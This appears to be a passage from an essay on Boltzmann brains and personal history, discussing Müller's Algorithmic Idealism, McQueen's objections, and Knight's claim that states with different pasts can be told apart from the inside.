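McQueen and Müller's paper, published in July 2026, is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree write together to find out exactly where they differ. McQueen believes in an external physical world. Müller defends Algorithmic Idealism, the view that momentary first-person states, or *self states*, are fundamental and the physical world emerges from them.

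For Müller, a self state is a pattern that an ordinary brain and any number of Boltzmann brains could contain. Asking which of them you are makes no more sense than asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or your right. You can still ask what will happen to you next. Müller's theory makes the next state more probable the more simply it continues the present one, with simplicity measured by the length of the computer program needed to produce it. An ordinary minute fits the regularities in your memories and sudden disintegration in a flood of radiation does not, so on this theory you should expect the ordinary minute, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

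McQueen objects that a self state includes more than the person is aware of. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might already register the conditions around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller replies that the surroundings of nearly all Boltzmann brains are random, so the brain contains almost no information about them. McQueen also asks what the theory assigns probabilities to, given that it contains no lasting selves for things to happen to. Müller agrees that this question needs more work, as does the question of how people should make predictions when they can access only part of their own state.

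*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026) agrees with Müller on cosmology. It argues that the problem would arise even in a universe without Boltzmann brains, because anyone who didn't initially expect simple regularities would have to conclude that she was probably a Boltzmann brain. According to the paper, there is no reason to judge a model of the universe by how many Boltzmann brains it predicts. The May paper on the cyclic universe does judge a model this way, so researchers disagree about whether the counting is a useful test or a mistake about probability.

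Müller's answer covers what a person should expect next, not whether the events she remembers took place. But Knight would recognize one feature of a simplified version of the theory. In this version, a self state fixes its past, like the pile of bills on the spike. The state is a string of 0s and 1s, and each moment adds a digit at the end, so 0110 can only have come from 011, and that only from 01. Müller adopts this version mainly because it makes the mathematics easier, and admits that it treats people as if they never forgot anything. Even in this version, a person might not be able to work out her past, because she is conscious of only part of the string.

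### What a mind can find by looking inward

If internalists are right, a false past would feel just like a real one. Nobody could then tell by introspection whether their conscious state was constituted by its past, because they would have to notice a difference between being in that state with the right history and being in it without.

Introspection is no more help if Dretske is right. A creature without the right history would feel nothing, so nobody could find herself having an experience without that history. Someone in pain could infer that she had an evolutionary past, but only if she already had good reason to believe Dretske's theory. Both views predict what an ordinary person finds when she looks inward, so she can't tell by introspection which is right.

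Knight is more optimistic. He claims that Boltzmann brains are impossible and that conscious states with different histories can "distinguish themselves" from the inside. If so, a mind could tell that it had a real past without relying on records or a theory.

Some of Knight's own examples make this hard to believe. He says that the taxpayer who gets a cheque may not know that a quantum error caused it, and the man would feel just as pleased if he believed a clerk had made the mistake. More generally, Knight says that a person whose state depends on a series of measurements "need not be consciously aware" of their outcomes. Even his argument against building a lottery winner from scratch doesn't depend on the winner noticing anything wrong with his memories.

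Perhaps Knight means only that the states are different, whether or not a person can tell which one she is in. Two shades of white can be so close that someone who sees a wall in one shade today and the other tomorrow thinks it hasn't changed. States with different histories could be similarly hard to tell apart, but then the difference wouldn't help someone tell whether her past was real.

If Knight means that people can use the difference, an experiment could test this. A quantum device could choose A or B at random for each of a thousand volunteers and flash the letter on a screen. A year later, the experimenters could ask those who had forgotten their letter to guess it. If the guesses were no better than chance, the volunteers evidently couldn't detect that part of their history. If they were better, the letter had probably left a trace in the brain, and an accidental duplicate with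 the same trace would make the same guess, although it had never seen the screen.

Knight's theorem doesn't provide the missing assurance either, because it exempts first conscious states. A newly formed Boltzmann brain that lasted long enough could go through Knight's argument and conclude that it had lived the life it seemed to remember.
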